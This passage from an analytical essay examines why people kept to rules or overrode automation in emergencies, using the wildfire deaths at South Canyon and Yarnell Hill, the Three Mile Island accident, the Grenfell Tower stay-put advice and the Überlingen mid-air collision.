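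### The claim about 23 deaths

In the findings of the 1995 workshop, Putnam extended the argument to other fires, writing that agencies had lost 23 people since 1990 "who might have survived had they simply dropped their tools and equipment." A year later he said that 23 people had died trying to escape uphill with their gear, and that most would have lived without it. Neither account names the fires or shows the estimates behind these claims.

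A later count helps in judging whether Putnam's total of 23 is plausible. *Wildland Fire Fatalities in the United States* (Mangan, 1999) reports that fires overran and killed 39 firefighters between 1990 and 1998. At least four of them died after 1995, so Putnam's 23 would be about two thirds or more of all such deaths by the time of the workshop. Fourteen firefighters died at South Canyon, and six died on the Dude Fire in Arizona in 1990. Even if Putnam's total includes all 20, the remaining three must have died on other fires.

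That many people may well have died running uphill with their packs on, but it is less likely that dropping the packs would have saved them all. Mangan reports that some of those overrun had no shelter or could not reach it, and that others died because they tried to outrun the fire when they should have got under a shelter. Advice to drop everything and run faster might have encouraged that last group to make this mistake. The number is better read as a count of people for whom speed might have mattered than of deaths caused by heavy packs.

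### Weick's ten reasons for keeping tools

In 1996 Weick listed ten possible reasons why firefighters at Mann Gulch and South Canyon kept their tools. They fall into four groups: the order itself, what people know how to do, what dropping a tool means to them, and how they read the situation. The table separates what South Canyon witnesses said from what Weick or others inferred.

| Group | Reason | Why the person keeps the tools | Basis at South Canyon |
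|---|---|---|---|
| The order | Listening | They do not hear it | Inference: the fire was roaring as Haugh and Erickson shouted |
| The order | Justification | Nobody tells them why | Inference: Haugh thought they did not know what was behind them |
| The order | Trust | They doubt the person giving it | Inference: local crews, hotshots and jumpers from five bases had only just come together |
| Know-how | Skill at dropping | They have never practised it | Testimony: Rhoades looked for a spot where his saw would not burn |
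| Know-how | Skill with the replacement activity | They are unsure of the alternative, such as a shelter | Partly testimony: some firefighters doubted that shelters worked |
| Meaning | Control | Holding tools makes them feel safe | Testimony: Petrilli grew more afraid when the gear went down |
| Meaning | Failure | Dropping tools admits defeat | Testimony: Rhoades compared it to running up a white flag |
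| Meaning | Identity | Firefighters have tools | Partly testimony: Rhoades could hardly believe he was putting down his saw |
| The situation | Social dynamics | Everyone else is keeping theirs | Inference: each person in a line sees mainly the people ahead |
| The situation | Consequences | Dropping them seems to make little difference | Inference: the fire's path up the draws may have suggested that it would miss them |

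Rhoades and Petrilli were among the eight jumpers who went up the ridge, left three chainsaws and some tools behind, kept their packs, and lived. They can say how it felt to drop a saw, and it evidently felt awful. But both dropped their gear anyway, so their testimony cannot show that the same feeling stopped anyone on the west flank from doing so.

Rhoades also described something that fits none of the ten reasons very well. He had climbed about 300 yards before he realised the saw was still on his shoulder. Until then he had not thought about dropping it, so he had not been refusing to. Trainers could address this fairly easily by making the order to escape a cue to drop the saw before taking a step.

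Weick suggests that social dynamics may keep firefighters from dropping their tools. Each person in a line may be frightened, see the person in front still carrying tools, and conclude that nobody else is worried. Those at the back feel the heat first, and nobody is looking at them. This explanation is an inference, but it deserves more weight than most because the investigators recorded people copying one another at South Canyon, when most of the line stopped after two jumpers began to open their shelters. If people copy the leader's decision to stop, they may well copy a decision to keep a pack, in which case training the person at the front would matter most.

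Putnam adds a cause that crews and managers could change. He wrote in 1996 that there was a stigma against dropping packs, using a shelter and leaving the fireline, and that each stigma pushed firefighters to take more risk. Smokejumpers also learned early to bring back everything an aircraft had dropped to them, and equipment is expensive. A firefighter who threw away a saw would have to explain the loss if the fire then died down.

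### The Butte Fire and Yarnell Hill

Firefighters with the same kind of shelter did far better on the Butte Fire in Idaho's Salmon National Forest. On 29 August 1985, a fire burning through the treetops trapped 73 of them. They lay under their shelters for an hour or more, and all survived. Five spent the night in hospital with heat exhaustion, smoke inhalation or dehydration.

The ground explains much of the difference. Bulldozers had already cleared large openings along the fireline at the Butte Fire, so the crews had somewhere to go with little left to burn. They also had time to get in and settle. The people on the west flank at South Canyon had a narrow strip through dense brush, on a slope of up to 55%, and perhaps two minutes after the new fire started below them. Training may have helped the Butte Fire crews, but the better ground and extra time would have helped an untrained crew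 too, so the comparison cannot show how much the training contributed.

On 30 June 2013, nineteen members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots died at Yarnell Hill, Arizona, after leaving ground that had already burned. They were heading through unburned brush towards a ranch that firefighters had identified as a safety zone when thunderstorm winds turned the fire towards them and it cut them off in a basin. Their superintendent, Eric Marsh, radioed that they were preparing a place for their shelters and burning out the brush around it. This was close to Dodge's escape fire, and they needed their tools to do it. The fire reached them before they could clear enough ground.

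Parrish, Clark and Holloway treat this as another collapse of sensemaking. Weick's account does seem to apply in part, since the Granite Mountain crew may have kept relying on an earlier picture of the fire after the wind had changed it, much as the men at Mann Gulch kept expecting a routine fire. But his description of a crew falling apart does not apply, because the Granite Mountain men knew one another, had a clear chain of command and stayed together to the end.

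It is also doubtful whether they had lost their grasp of the situation when they left the burned ground. They were going from one place they thought safe to another, and might have reached it if the wind had changed later. Nobody who made the decision survived to explain it, so anyone who says they had must infer it from their movements and a few radio messages. A confident crew with out-of-date information about the fire would have moved and used the radio in the same way.

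### What training changed

Putnam wanted mandatory courses in escape and shelter use, with yearly refreshers, and practice at resisting the urge to carry tools while running. The agencies adopted much of this. American wildland firefighters now practise opening a shelter in their annual refresher, and the 1995 workshop helped lead to formal training in leadership and decision making. Under the NWCG's pocket guide, firefighters who are escaping should drop any gear they will not need for a shelter and keep the shelter, gloves, a hand tool, a quart of water and a radio. They keep the hand tool to clear the ground, so the rule is narrower than the slogan "drop your tools." It also means they don't have to decide what to do with their gear while escaping, as Rhoades did on the hillside.

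The evidence that the training saves lives is weak. In Mangan's figures, deaths from being overrun by fire fell from 17 in 1994 to one in 1997 and one in 1998, even as the number of people trapped rose. The training could explain the drop, but so could a few years without a disaster like South Canyon, which accounted for 14 of the 17 deaths. In 1992, before any of the reforms, nobody died this way. Agencies have since introduced a shelter that resists direct flame better, so later survivals may be due as much to the new equipment as to firefighters learning to drop their tools.

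## Trust in written procedures: Three Mile Island and Grenfell Tower

The men at Mann Gulch had perhaps 20 seconds to decide whether to trust Dodge's fire. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had more than an hour and a half to undo a mistake but failed to do so. In 2017, the London Fire Brigade kept advising people to stay inside the burning Grenfell Tower for most of an hour after it should have withdrawn that advice. Both groups followed a sound rule that had worked for years but was not written for the fault they faced.

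### A leak that looked like too much water

The reactor at Three Mile Island kept its cooling water under such high pressure that it stayed liquid at around 600°F. A tank called the pressurizer held the pressure steady. It normally contained water with steam on top, and the steam absorbed small changes in the water's volume. If the tank filled completely with water, which engineers call "going solid", no steam was left to absorb these changes. Water hardly compresses, so a slight warming could then raise the pressure sharply and damage the pipes. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer go solid.

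Just after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps supplying the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. According to the NRC, the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

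The times below come from the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | The relief valve opens and sticks |
| 4:02 | Two emergency pumps start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| About 4:05 | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 4:06 | Water in the reactor begins to boil |
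| 4:11 | An alarm signals water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | The operators switch off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 6:22 | They close a backup valve, which ends the leak |
| About 7:20 | They restart the emergency injection |

The operators cut the flow from the emergency pumps because the water level in the pressurizer was climbing fast. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the controls, told the commission that he thought the pumps were adding too much water and that the system would soon "go solid", or fill completely with water.

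The level was climbing because steam was escaping from the top of the pressurizer, and water from the rest of the system moved up to take its place. The falling pressure then lowered the water's boiling point, from near 650°F at the plant's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch to near 580°F at 1,300 pounds. Once water in the reactor began to boil, the steam bubbles pushed still more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge was probably accurate, but it measured the water in the pressurizer, and the plant had no gauge for the water around the core.

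According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, after the operators intervened, about 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through a drain line, while a single pump added 50. The net loss from the reactor was over 750 gallons a minute. Some of the loss through the drain line was deliberate, because the operators were still trying to lower the water level in the pressurizer.

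At full flow, the emergency pumps had been adding more water than the valve was losing. If the operators had left them alone, the pressurizer would probably have filled to the top and water would have run out through the valve. The operators had learned to prevent that condition, but the core would have stayed safely under water. Running the pumps was a counterintuitive protective action that the automatic system had already started, and the operators overrode it prematurely. About half the core melted. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been "relatively insignificant" if the operators or their supervisors had kept the emergency cooling running in the early stages.

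### Why nobody corrected it for so long

The core probably began to emerge from the water soon after the last main coolant pumps stopped at 5:41, so the operators had over 90 minutes to prevent the damage by turning the injection back up. They also had evidence of a leak. Water was collecting in the bottom of the building, and a tank that caught the discharge from the relief valve had overflowed. One reading on the pipe leading from the valve was 228°F, and under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. But the valve had leaked slightly before the accident, so the staff were used to readings close to 200°F and had learned to discount high temperatures there.

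More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. They also spent part of the first eight minutes discovering that someone had left two valves closed on the backup supply to the steam generators. This was a real fault, and finding it may have made it easier for the operators to believe they had found the cause of the trouble.

The operators' training had made it hard to interpret a rising pressurizer level combined with falling reactor pressure. The simulator they had practised on could not reproduce that combination. In the usual picture of a leak, level and pressure fall together, so although the operators could see that the pressure was low, the level seemed to rule out a leak.

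Others in the industry already knew that cutting back the emergency injection was dangerous. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also cut back the emergency injection. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, no harm followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could well uncover the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

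The crew had a definite belief about the state of the reactor, and if it had been true, cutting the flow would have been correct. It would therefore be unfair to describe them as careless or as distrusting automation. The invented firefighter in the earlier example made the same kind of mistake by running for the ridge. However, the operators could have reversed their decision at any time by turning a control, while a firefighter who starts running uphill can't easily go back.

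Someone arriving for the next shift is usually credited with noticing that the temperatures near the relief valve were too high. The operators then closed the backup valve, which stopped the leak, but they did not realise how much water had already been lost. They did not restore full injection of cooling water for almost another hour, and the Kemeny Commission could not explain the delay.

### Making a safety system finish what it starts

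One obvious remedy is to design an emergency system to finish its job once it starts. American engineers had written this principle into their standards before the accident. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, which the NRC dates to October 1973, applies the principle to a protective action that an operator starts by hand: "once initiated, it will go to completion". The document cites section 4.16 of IEEE 279, a 1971 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

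The successor standard, IEEE 603, keeps the requirement in clause 5.2, under which the sequence of protective actions "shall continue until completion". In practice, this means using a circuit that stays on after the signal that triggered it disappears. Suppose a low-pressure signal starts a pump, and the pump raises the pressure enough for the signal to disappear. Without such a circuit, the pump would stop and the pressure would fall again. According to the NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), reviewers should check a plant's logic diagrams for "seal-in" features that let the action finish.

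This protects against a signal that comes and goes, but it would not have stopped Frederick. The standard requires a deliberate act by an operator to return the system to normal, and it also allows operators to intervene deliberately before then, as he did. To prevent that, a designer would have to lock the operators out. Designers of automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft face the same choice.

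The standards committee had trouble deciding when a protective action is complete. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) reports that engineers voting on an earlier edition of the standard asked whether the requirement for operator action ruled out letting a system switch itself off. They asked because a pump that refills a tank may need to stop when the tank is full. The committee changed the wording to clarify the point. An action can therefore be complete without running forever, but somebody has to define completion beforehand. At Three Mile Island, the operators in effect defined it as a high level in the pressurizer.

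Equipment can also interrupt a protective action by shutting down to prevent damage to itself. For example, a pump may have a device that trips it, or shuts it off, when it overheats. This is sensible in normal operation but could lead to the loss of the reactor core in an emergency. The NRC's *Issue 110 Equipment Protective Devices Engineered Safety Features* describes how designers block some of the less essential trips, so that the equipment keeps running and an alarm sounds instead. They may do this only if the operator has enough time to respond to the alarm and decide whether to keep the equipment running at the risk of destroying it. Otherwise, the trip remains automatic.

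The requirement's legal status depends on when a plant was licensed. Under the NRC's guidance, plants with construction permits from before 1971 can follow the terms of their original licences, those with permits from then until May 1999 can use either standard, and applications filed since must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, which the NRC issued in December 2025, proposed adding the 2018 edition, and the NRC (2026) was still treating this as a proposal in late January. In draft guidance for the change, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), NRC staff accept that developers of reactors with inherent or passive safety features may be able to justify alternatives to certain criteria. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's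 reactor licensing revamp* describes a separate proposal to let companies request alternatives to a wider range of the NRC's requirements. An alternative may be quite reasonable for a reactor that cools itself without pumps, since operators may have no pump to stop.

### When operators may stop the injection

The more direct answer to Three Mile Island was to say when an operator may stop the pumps. In early April 1979, about a week after the accident, the NRC sent instructions to plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. If high-pressure injection had started automatically because of low pressure, operators had to leave it on until they met one of two conditions:

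- the low-pressure pumps, which take over once the pressure is low enough, had each been delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, with the plant stable, for 20 minutes; or
- the high-pressure injection had been running for 20 minutes, and the water in the pipes to and from the reactor was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the existing pressure.

If the 50°F margin disappeared after operators stopped the pumps, they had to restart them. The NRC also told operators not to rely on the pressurizer level alone.

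Subcooling is the number of degrees by which water is below its boiling point. To find it, an operator reads the pressure, looks up the boiling point at that pressure, and subtracts the water's actual temperature. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 580°F, so water at 520°F has a margin of 60°F. If there is no margin, the water may be turning to steam, and a high level in the pressurizer no longer shows that the core is covered. The crew at Three Mile Island could see both the pressure and the temperature, but nobody had taught them to calculate the margin in an emergency. Plants have since installed meters that calculate it for operators.

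The 20-minute wait is there because readings change fast early in an accident, and one of them may look reassuring for a minute or two. Frederick cut the flow after about two and a half minutes. A fixed wait would have prevented that even if he had still been completely wrong about the leak.

Later emergency procedures, such as those for Westinghouse reactors, typically have operators check four things before they stop the injection: that the water is far enough below boiling, that the steam generators can remove heat, that the pressure is steady or rising, and that the pressurizer contains enough water. When Frederick reduced the flow, he would have passed only the last check. The pressurizer level was high, but the pressure was falling, the steam generators were getting no water, and the reactor's cooling water was about to reach its boiling point.

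These conditions carry risks. Injecting cold water into a hot reactor vessel for a long time strains the steel, and at high pressure the strain can crack a vessel that years of radiation have made brittle. The 1979 instructions limited the injection for that reason. If the pumps start by mistake when there is no leak, they can also fill the pressurizer and force water through valves built for steam. Operators therefore had good reason to fear going solid, but their training had put avoiding it ahead of preventing a worse danger.

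### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Before the accident, an operator in an emergency generally had to work out what had happened and then find the procedure for that event, such as a broken pipe or a failed steam generator tube. This method works well if the diagnosis is right, but an operator who gets it wrong may carry out every step correctly and still damage the reactor.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required the industry to rewrite its emergency procedures, and the manufacturers and plant owners based the new ones on symptoms. Operators first protect a few basic functions, such as keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, the core covered and heat flowing out of it. At Babcock & Wilcox plants, loss of the subcooling margin became a reason to start full injection, whatever had caused it. Operators still look for the cause, such as a stuck valve, but they don't have to find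 it before they act to protect the core.

In a sense, the operators at Three Mile Island were already responding to a symptom. They saw a high water level and reduced the flow, and they could apply the rule "never go solid" by reading a gauge, without diagnosing the problem. How well a symptom-based procedure works therefore depends on which symptoms it uses. The newer procedures improve on the old rule mainly because they combine several readings and tie them to the goal of keeping the fuel covered with water.

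Operators also have to check that the safety systems they need have started and continue to run. This check is among the immediate actions that operators memorize, which the NRC describes in its paper on protective devices. At Three Mile Island, the operators noticed the emergency pumps start but treated them as part of the problem.

### Why residents stay in a burning building

The "stay put" rule at Grenfell Tower also had a good engineering reason. In a British block of flats, builders are supposed to surround each flat with walls, floors and a front door that hold back fire long enough for firefighters to put it out. Residents elsewhere in the building can therefore remain at home, while anyone whose own flat is affected by fire or smoke should leave. This keeps people out of smoky corridors and leaves the stairs clear for firefighters, which matters especially in a tower with one staircase.

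The stay-put policy nearly always works. According to guidance the Local Government Association published in 2011, there were more than 8,000 fires in purpose-built blocks of flats in 2009–10. The fire service had to help more than five people evacuate in only 22 of them, or about one in 360. The figure leaves out people who walked out by themselves, so it does not show how often everyone who stayed was safe, but it explains why a fire officer would expect the policy to work.

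At Grenfell it failed because a recent refurbishment had added cladding panels to the outside walls, with cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. According to Good Morning America's *Inquiry finds that 'stay put' strategy failed in deadly London tower blaze*, the first emergency call came just before 1:00 a.m. on 14 June 2017, about a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. The flames got out near the kitchen window and reached the 23rd floor within 30 minutes. They then spread around the building and came back in through windows on many floors. The walls between the flats could do little to stop a fire that travelled around them, and 72 people died.

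The brigade had dealt with a similar fire in 2009 at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London. The fire spread up the outside of the building and six people died, some after emergency operators had advised them to stay in their flats. As with Davis-Besse, the earlier accident had exposed the weakness in the rule, but the people who faced the next one had not learned enough from it.

### The missing hour

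The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded that the incident commander should have withdrawn the stay-put advice between 1:30 and 1:50 a.m. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*, by the journalist Peter Apps, gives the same times and says that residents continued to receive the advice until 2:47. That is 57 to 77 minutes too late. Before the findings came out, Good Morning America reported that the inquiry's fire engineering expert, Barbara Lane, had judged that the policy failed early in the night. According to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*, she thought the decision to withdraw the advice was not easy, but she could find no clear reason for the delay after 1:40. She was most troubled by the delay after 2:06, when the brigade declared a major incident.

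The fire kept spreading during that interval. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry used police helicopter film to show that by 2:23 the flames had spread from the east face to the south face. The fire was now outside the windows of people on the south side, but the official advice did not change for another 24 minutes.

Inquiries judge events knowing the outcome. Moore-Bick's team tried to allow for that by dividing the night into short periods and asking what people knew, or should have known, at the end of each. This approach cannot remove hindsight, because someone still has to decide what a competent commander "should" have noticed. But the finding rests largely on evidence available at the time. By 1:30 the fire had climbed to the top of the tower, in plain view of everyone outside.

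Moore-Bick's account helps explain why the commanders kept to the policy. He described it as "an article of faith" in the brigade, and Inside Housing quotes his finding that the brigade's officers were reluctant to believe a building could fail to comply with the building regulations. The policy depended on the building containing the fire, and an officer who assumed that the walls and cladding met the regulations had little reason to think that the fire would spread to other flats.

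They also had no alternative to the policy. National guidance called for contingency plans, including a plan to evacuate if stay put became untenable, but the brigade had none for Grenfell. ITV News' *Grenfell fire* (2019) reports the inquiry's conclusion that the brigade's preparation was "gravely inadequate". Its incident commanders had not been trained to recognise when a tower needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation. Weick lists uncertainty about the alternative among the reasons firefighters keep their tools, and a commander who has never practised evacuating a tower is in much the same position.

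Even a firm order to leave would have been hard to deliver. Lane noted that Grenfell had no fire alarm panel for warning residents. Firefighters would have had to use loudhailers, knock on doors or rely on the control room to telephone people. On the night, control room staff began telling callers to leave at about 2:35. Andrew Roe took command at the tower at 2:44 and withdrew the stay-put policy three minutes later, without knowing that the control room had already changed its advice.

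### The danger on the stairs

A serious objection to blaming the brigade for the delay is that the policy's failure did not prove that evacuation was better. Grenfell had one narrow staircase. Firefighters were climbing it with hoses and heavy equipment, and every door they opened could let smoke in. An order to leave would have sent scores of people onto the stairs in the dark, including small children and people who could not walk down unaided. If someone had collapsed, the people above might have been trapped in poisonous smoke. At 1:40, a family in a flat clear of smoke on the far side of the tower may have been safer there, for the moment, than on the stairs.

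The inquiry's reply was mostly about timing. It found that the stairs had less smoke before about 1:50 than later, and that 168 people had got out by then. They left while the official policy was still "stay put", although that policy had always allowed people to leave if fire or smoke reached their own flat. The stairs then began to fill with smoke, which was a risk to life by 2:20, but they were still passable for some residents, who came down later. Moore-Bick thought it should have been obvious by 1:50 that only a supervised mass evacuation would limit the number of deaths, and that "many more lives" would probably have been saved if the commander had ordered one by then.

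The reply is convincing for the period up to 1:50. Many people had just escaped by the stairs, and those who remained faced a fire that nobody could put out. The reply is weaker for the period after 2:20. The survival of people who came down then cannot show how likely others were to survive the same journey, because many of those left behind were older, higher up or less able to walk. Firefighters also found some of the dead in the stairs and lobbies. But staying was becoming more dangerous too. The objection supports deciding early, because the stairs became more dangerous the longer people waited.

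The inquiry could not calculate how many people an earlier order would have saved. The number depends on how quickly the message would have reached them, how many would have believed it after hearing the opposite, and whether firefighters could have helped those who needed carrying. An earlier order would probably have saved some people, and the number who could be saved probably fell steadily after 1:50.

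### Readings that could have ended each rule

The operators at Three Mile Island prematurely overrode a machine that was right, while the commanders at Grenfell delayed overriding a procedure that had become wrong. Yet the two groups behaved in much the same way. The operators cut the flow because they were following their rule about the pressurizer, and both groups kept to their rule long after the signs showed it was wrong, for about three hours at Three Mile Island and a little over one at Grenfell. A general instruction to trust procedures more, or to trust them less, would not have helped either group.

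Each rule depended on a condition that nobody had attached to it. "Never let the pressurizer fill" made sense while the water in the reactor was liquid, because only then did the pressurizer level indicate how much water the reactor held. "Stay put" made sense while the fire remained in the flat where it started. Both conditions had visible signs:

| | Three Mile Island | Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|
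| What the rule assumed | The water in the reactor is not boiling | The fire stays in one flat |
| Sign that the assumption had failed | Temperature at the boiling point for the existing pressure | Flames climbing past several floors, and residents on those floors reporting fire in their flats |
| Who could see it | Anyone in the control room who compared two readings | Commanders outside saw the flames, and control room staff heard the calls |
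| When it appeared | About 4:06, a minute or so after the operators cut the flow | By about 1:30 |
| When the group changed course | 6:22 for the leak, about 7:20 for the injection | Between 2:35 and 2:47 |

In both cases, someone had to combine two pieces of information. The operators at Three Mile Island had both on the same panels. At Grenfell, the commanders had one piece and the control room had the other, and they shared them poorly.

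The sign at Grenfell also needed some judgement. Flames from a burning room often lick up the wall and sometimes break the window above. If commanders evacuated a tower whenever that happened, residents would crowd the stairs in many fires where they were safer at home. A commander can also consider how far the fire has climbed, since 19 floors is very different from one, and whether it keeps spreading after firefighters have dealt with the original fire. At Grenfell, the outside of the building went on burning after they had put out the fire in the kitchen, which would not happen if the fire were confined to one flat.

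The policy's good record should have counted for little by then. Suppose that before the fire a commander gives stay put a 1 in 360 chance of failing, and that flames climbing to the top of a tower are 1,000 times as likely when the policy has failed as when it is holding (an invented figure). Seeing those flames raises the odds of failure from about 1 to 360 to almost 3 to 1, or a chance of roughly 73%. If the control room then passes on calls about fires in flats on several floors, and such calls are 100 times as likely when the policy has failed, the chance rises above 99%. This calculation treats the two signs as independent, which they are not entirely. A commander could reasonably have begun the night nearly certain that the policy would hold and been nearly certain half an hour later that it had failed.

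Newcomers seem to have helped in both cases. At Three Mile Island, someone arriving for the next shift looked again at the relief valve, and at Grenfell, Roe dropped the stay-put advice three minutes after taking command. Neither had spent the previous hours acting on the earlier assumption, so they had less to retract. But the evidence was also much stronger by the time they arrived, and the people already there might have changed their minds at the same moment. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Even so, asking someone from outside the room to check the main assumption has little downside when there is an hour to spare.

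Moore-Bick recommended national guidelines for evacuating high-rise buildings, training for commanders in when and how to evacuate, and equipment that would let firefighters sound an evacuation signal to all or part of a tower. The signal would help get the order to residents, which at Grenfell would have been slow even after a prompt decision. The training has to address the decision itself, and the nuclear instructions are a useful model because they give numerical thresholds of 50°F and 20 minutes. Fire commanders have no measure as exact as a boiling point, so any threshold for abandoning stay-put advice will sometimes lead them to evacuate a building unnecessarily.

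## Pilots and collision-avoidance commands

The operators at Three Mile Island had to work out from gauges why the emergency pumps were running. A pilot on a collision course gets a plainer message from a recorded voice, which says "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". But a controller may be giving the opposite order over the radio, and the pilot has a few seconds to choose which to follow.

The voice comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry.

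### From traffic alert to spoken command

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how far away each aircraft is, how fast the gap is closing, and how long remains until the two are closest. It issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"), usually 20 to 48 seconds before that point, to alert the crew to look out and get ready. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. This is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. TCAS never instructs pilots to turn.

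When both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange messages to keep their advisories compatible. If one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend" or gets no instruction that conflicts with it.

Pilots should respond to a collision-avoidance command within 5 seconds, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade body, and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. They should accelerate up or down at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical rate, usually 1,500 feet per minute for a climb or descent.

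At that rate, a level aircraft needs about 13.5 seconds to move 300 feet. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest point and 300 feet is enough, the pilot has about 11.5 seconds to decide, of which the designers allow 5.

TCAS does not take controllers' clearances into account. When an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, the crew and the controller know it will level off there, but TCAS projects the climb onwards and may issue a "level off" advisory. Such nuisance activations are common. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international pilots' and controllers' federations, asks pilots to avoid them by reducing their climb rate to 1,500 feet per minute for the last 1,000 feet.

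### When only one crew obeys

Suppose two aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, 25 seconds from meeting, and receive opposite advisories. A crew that responds as the designers expect will have climbed or descended about 460 feet by the time the aircraft meet. If both crews respond, the aircraft pass about 920 feet apart. If one crew responds and the other stays level, they pass about 460 feet apart. If one crew obeys "descend" and the other ignores "climb" and descends at the same rate, the aircraft are at the same altitude when they meet.

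A crew that holds its course despite an advisory loses part of the protection, but manoeuvring against the advisory can remove all of it, for the other crew as well. It may even cause a collision if the aircraft following its advisory would otherwise have stayed out of the way.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet, on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested, and was also handling a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had taken some of his warning equipment and telephone lines out of service. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its report of May 2004.

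| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev crew had just begun to descend when they received their first resolution advisory. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

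The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS or if both had followed the controller. TCAS would have separated the aircraft if the Tupolev had climbed. The controller ordered the Tupolev to descend too late to keep the distance that the rules require, but if neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended, and they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart.

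The Tupolev crew had reasons to defer to the controller. He spoke first, repeated his instruction, and told them about the other traffic, though he gave the wrong direction for it. Their operations manual described following air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators named the crew's manoeuvre against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on TCAS.

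As with Davis-Besse and Lakanal House, there had been an earlier warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The violent manoeuvre that followed injured about 100 people.

### Giving the machine priority

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. Under the current guidance, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller should stop giving that aircraft instructions until the pilot reports that the conflict is over or asks for help.

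TCAS recalculates every second and gives both crews compatible orders, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time, using radar data that may be several seconds old. These are reasons to give TCAS priority, though one can reasonably object that a controller can see traffic that TCAS has not treated as a threat and may know what the pilots intend. Giving controllers priority would also have settled the conflict at Überlingen, but controllers do not catch every potential collision, and TCAS is there for the ones they miss.

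The rule for controllers would not have stopped the first order at Überlingen, because that order came seven seconds before the advisory. In such cases, protection depends on pilots abandoning an order they have already started to carry out. In June 2011, over Switzerland, a Hahn Air business jet received a "climb" advisory and then a controller's clearance to descend. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the crew followed the controller and passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Both pilots were managers at the company, whose procedures forbade following the controller over the advisory, and investigators could not explain why they did so.

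Engineers also changed TCAS to cope better with a crew that disobeys. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could reverse an advisory, but not if the two aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within 100 feet of each other, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). Version 7.1, which European rules have required since December 2015, detects when one aircraft is not responding and reverses the advisory for the crew that is obeying, for example from "descend" to "climb, climb now". It also changes the other crew's advisory to match what they are already doing.

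The system can reverse an advisory only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the aircraft are closest. The collision at Überlingen came 36 seconds after the first advisories, so version 7.1 would have had a 22-second window in which it could tell the Boeing's crew to climb instead.

But a reversal works only if the crew that obeyed the first command also obeys a second, contradictory one, while the crew that disobeyed keeps doing what it was doing. If the Tupolev crew had changed their minds and started to climb just as the Boeing reversed, the two aircraft could have been in danger again.

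### What the 38% figure measures

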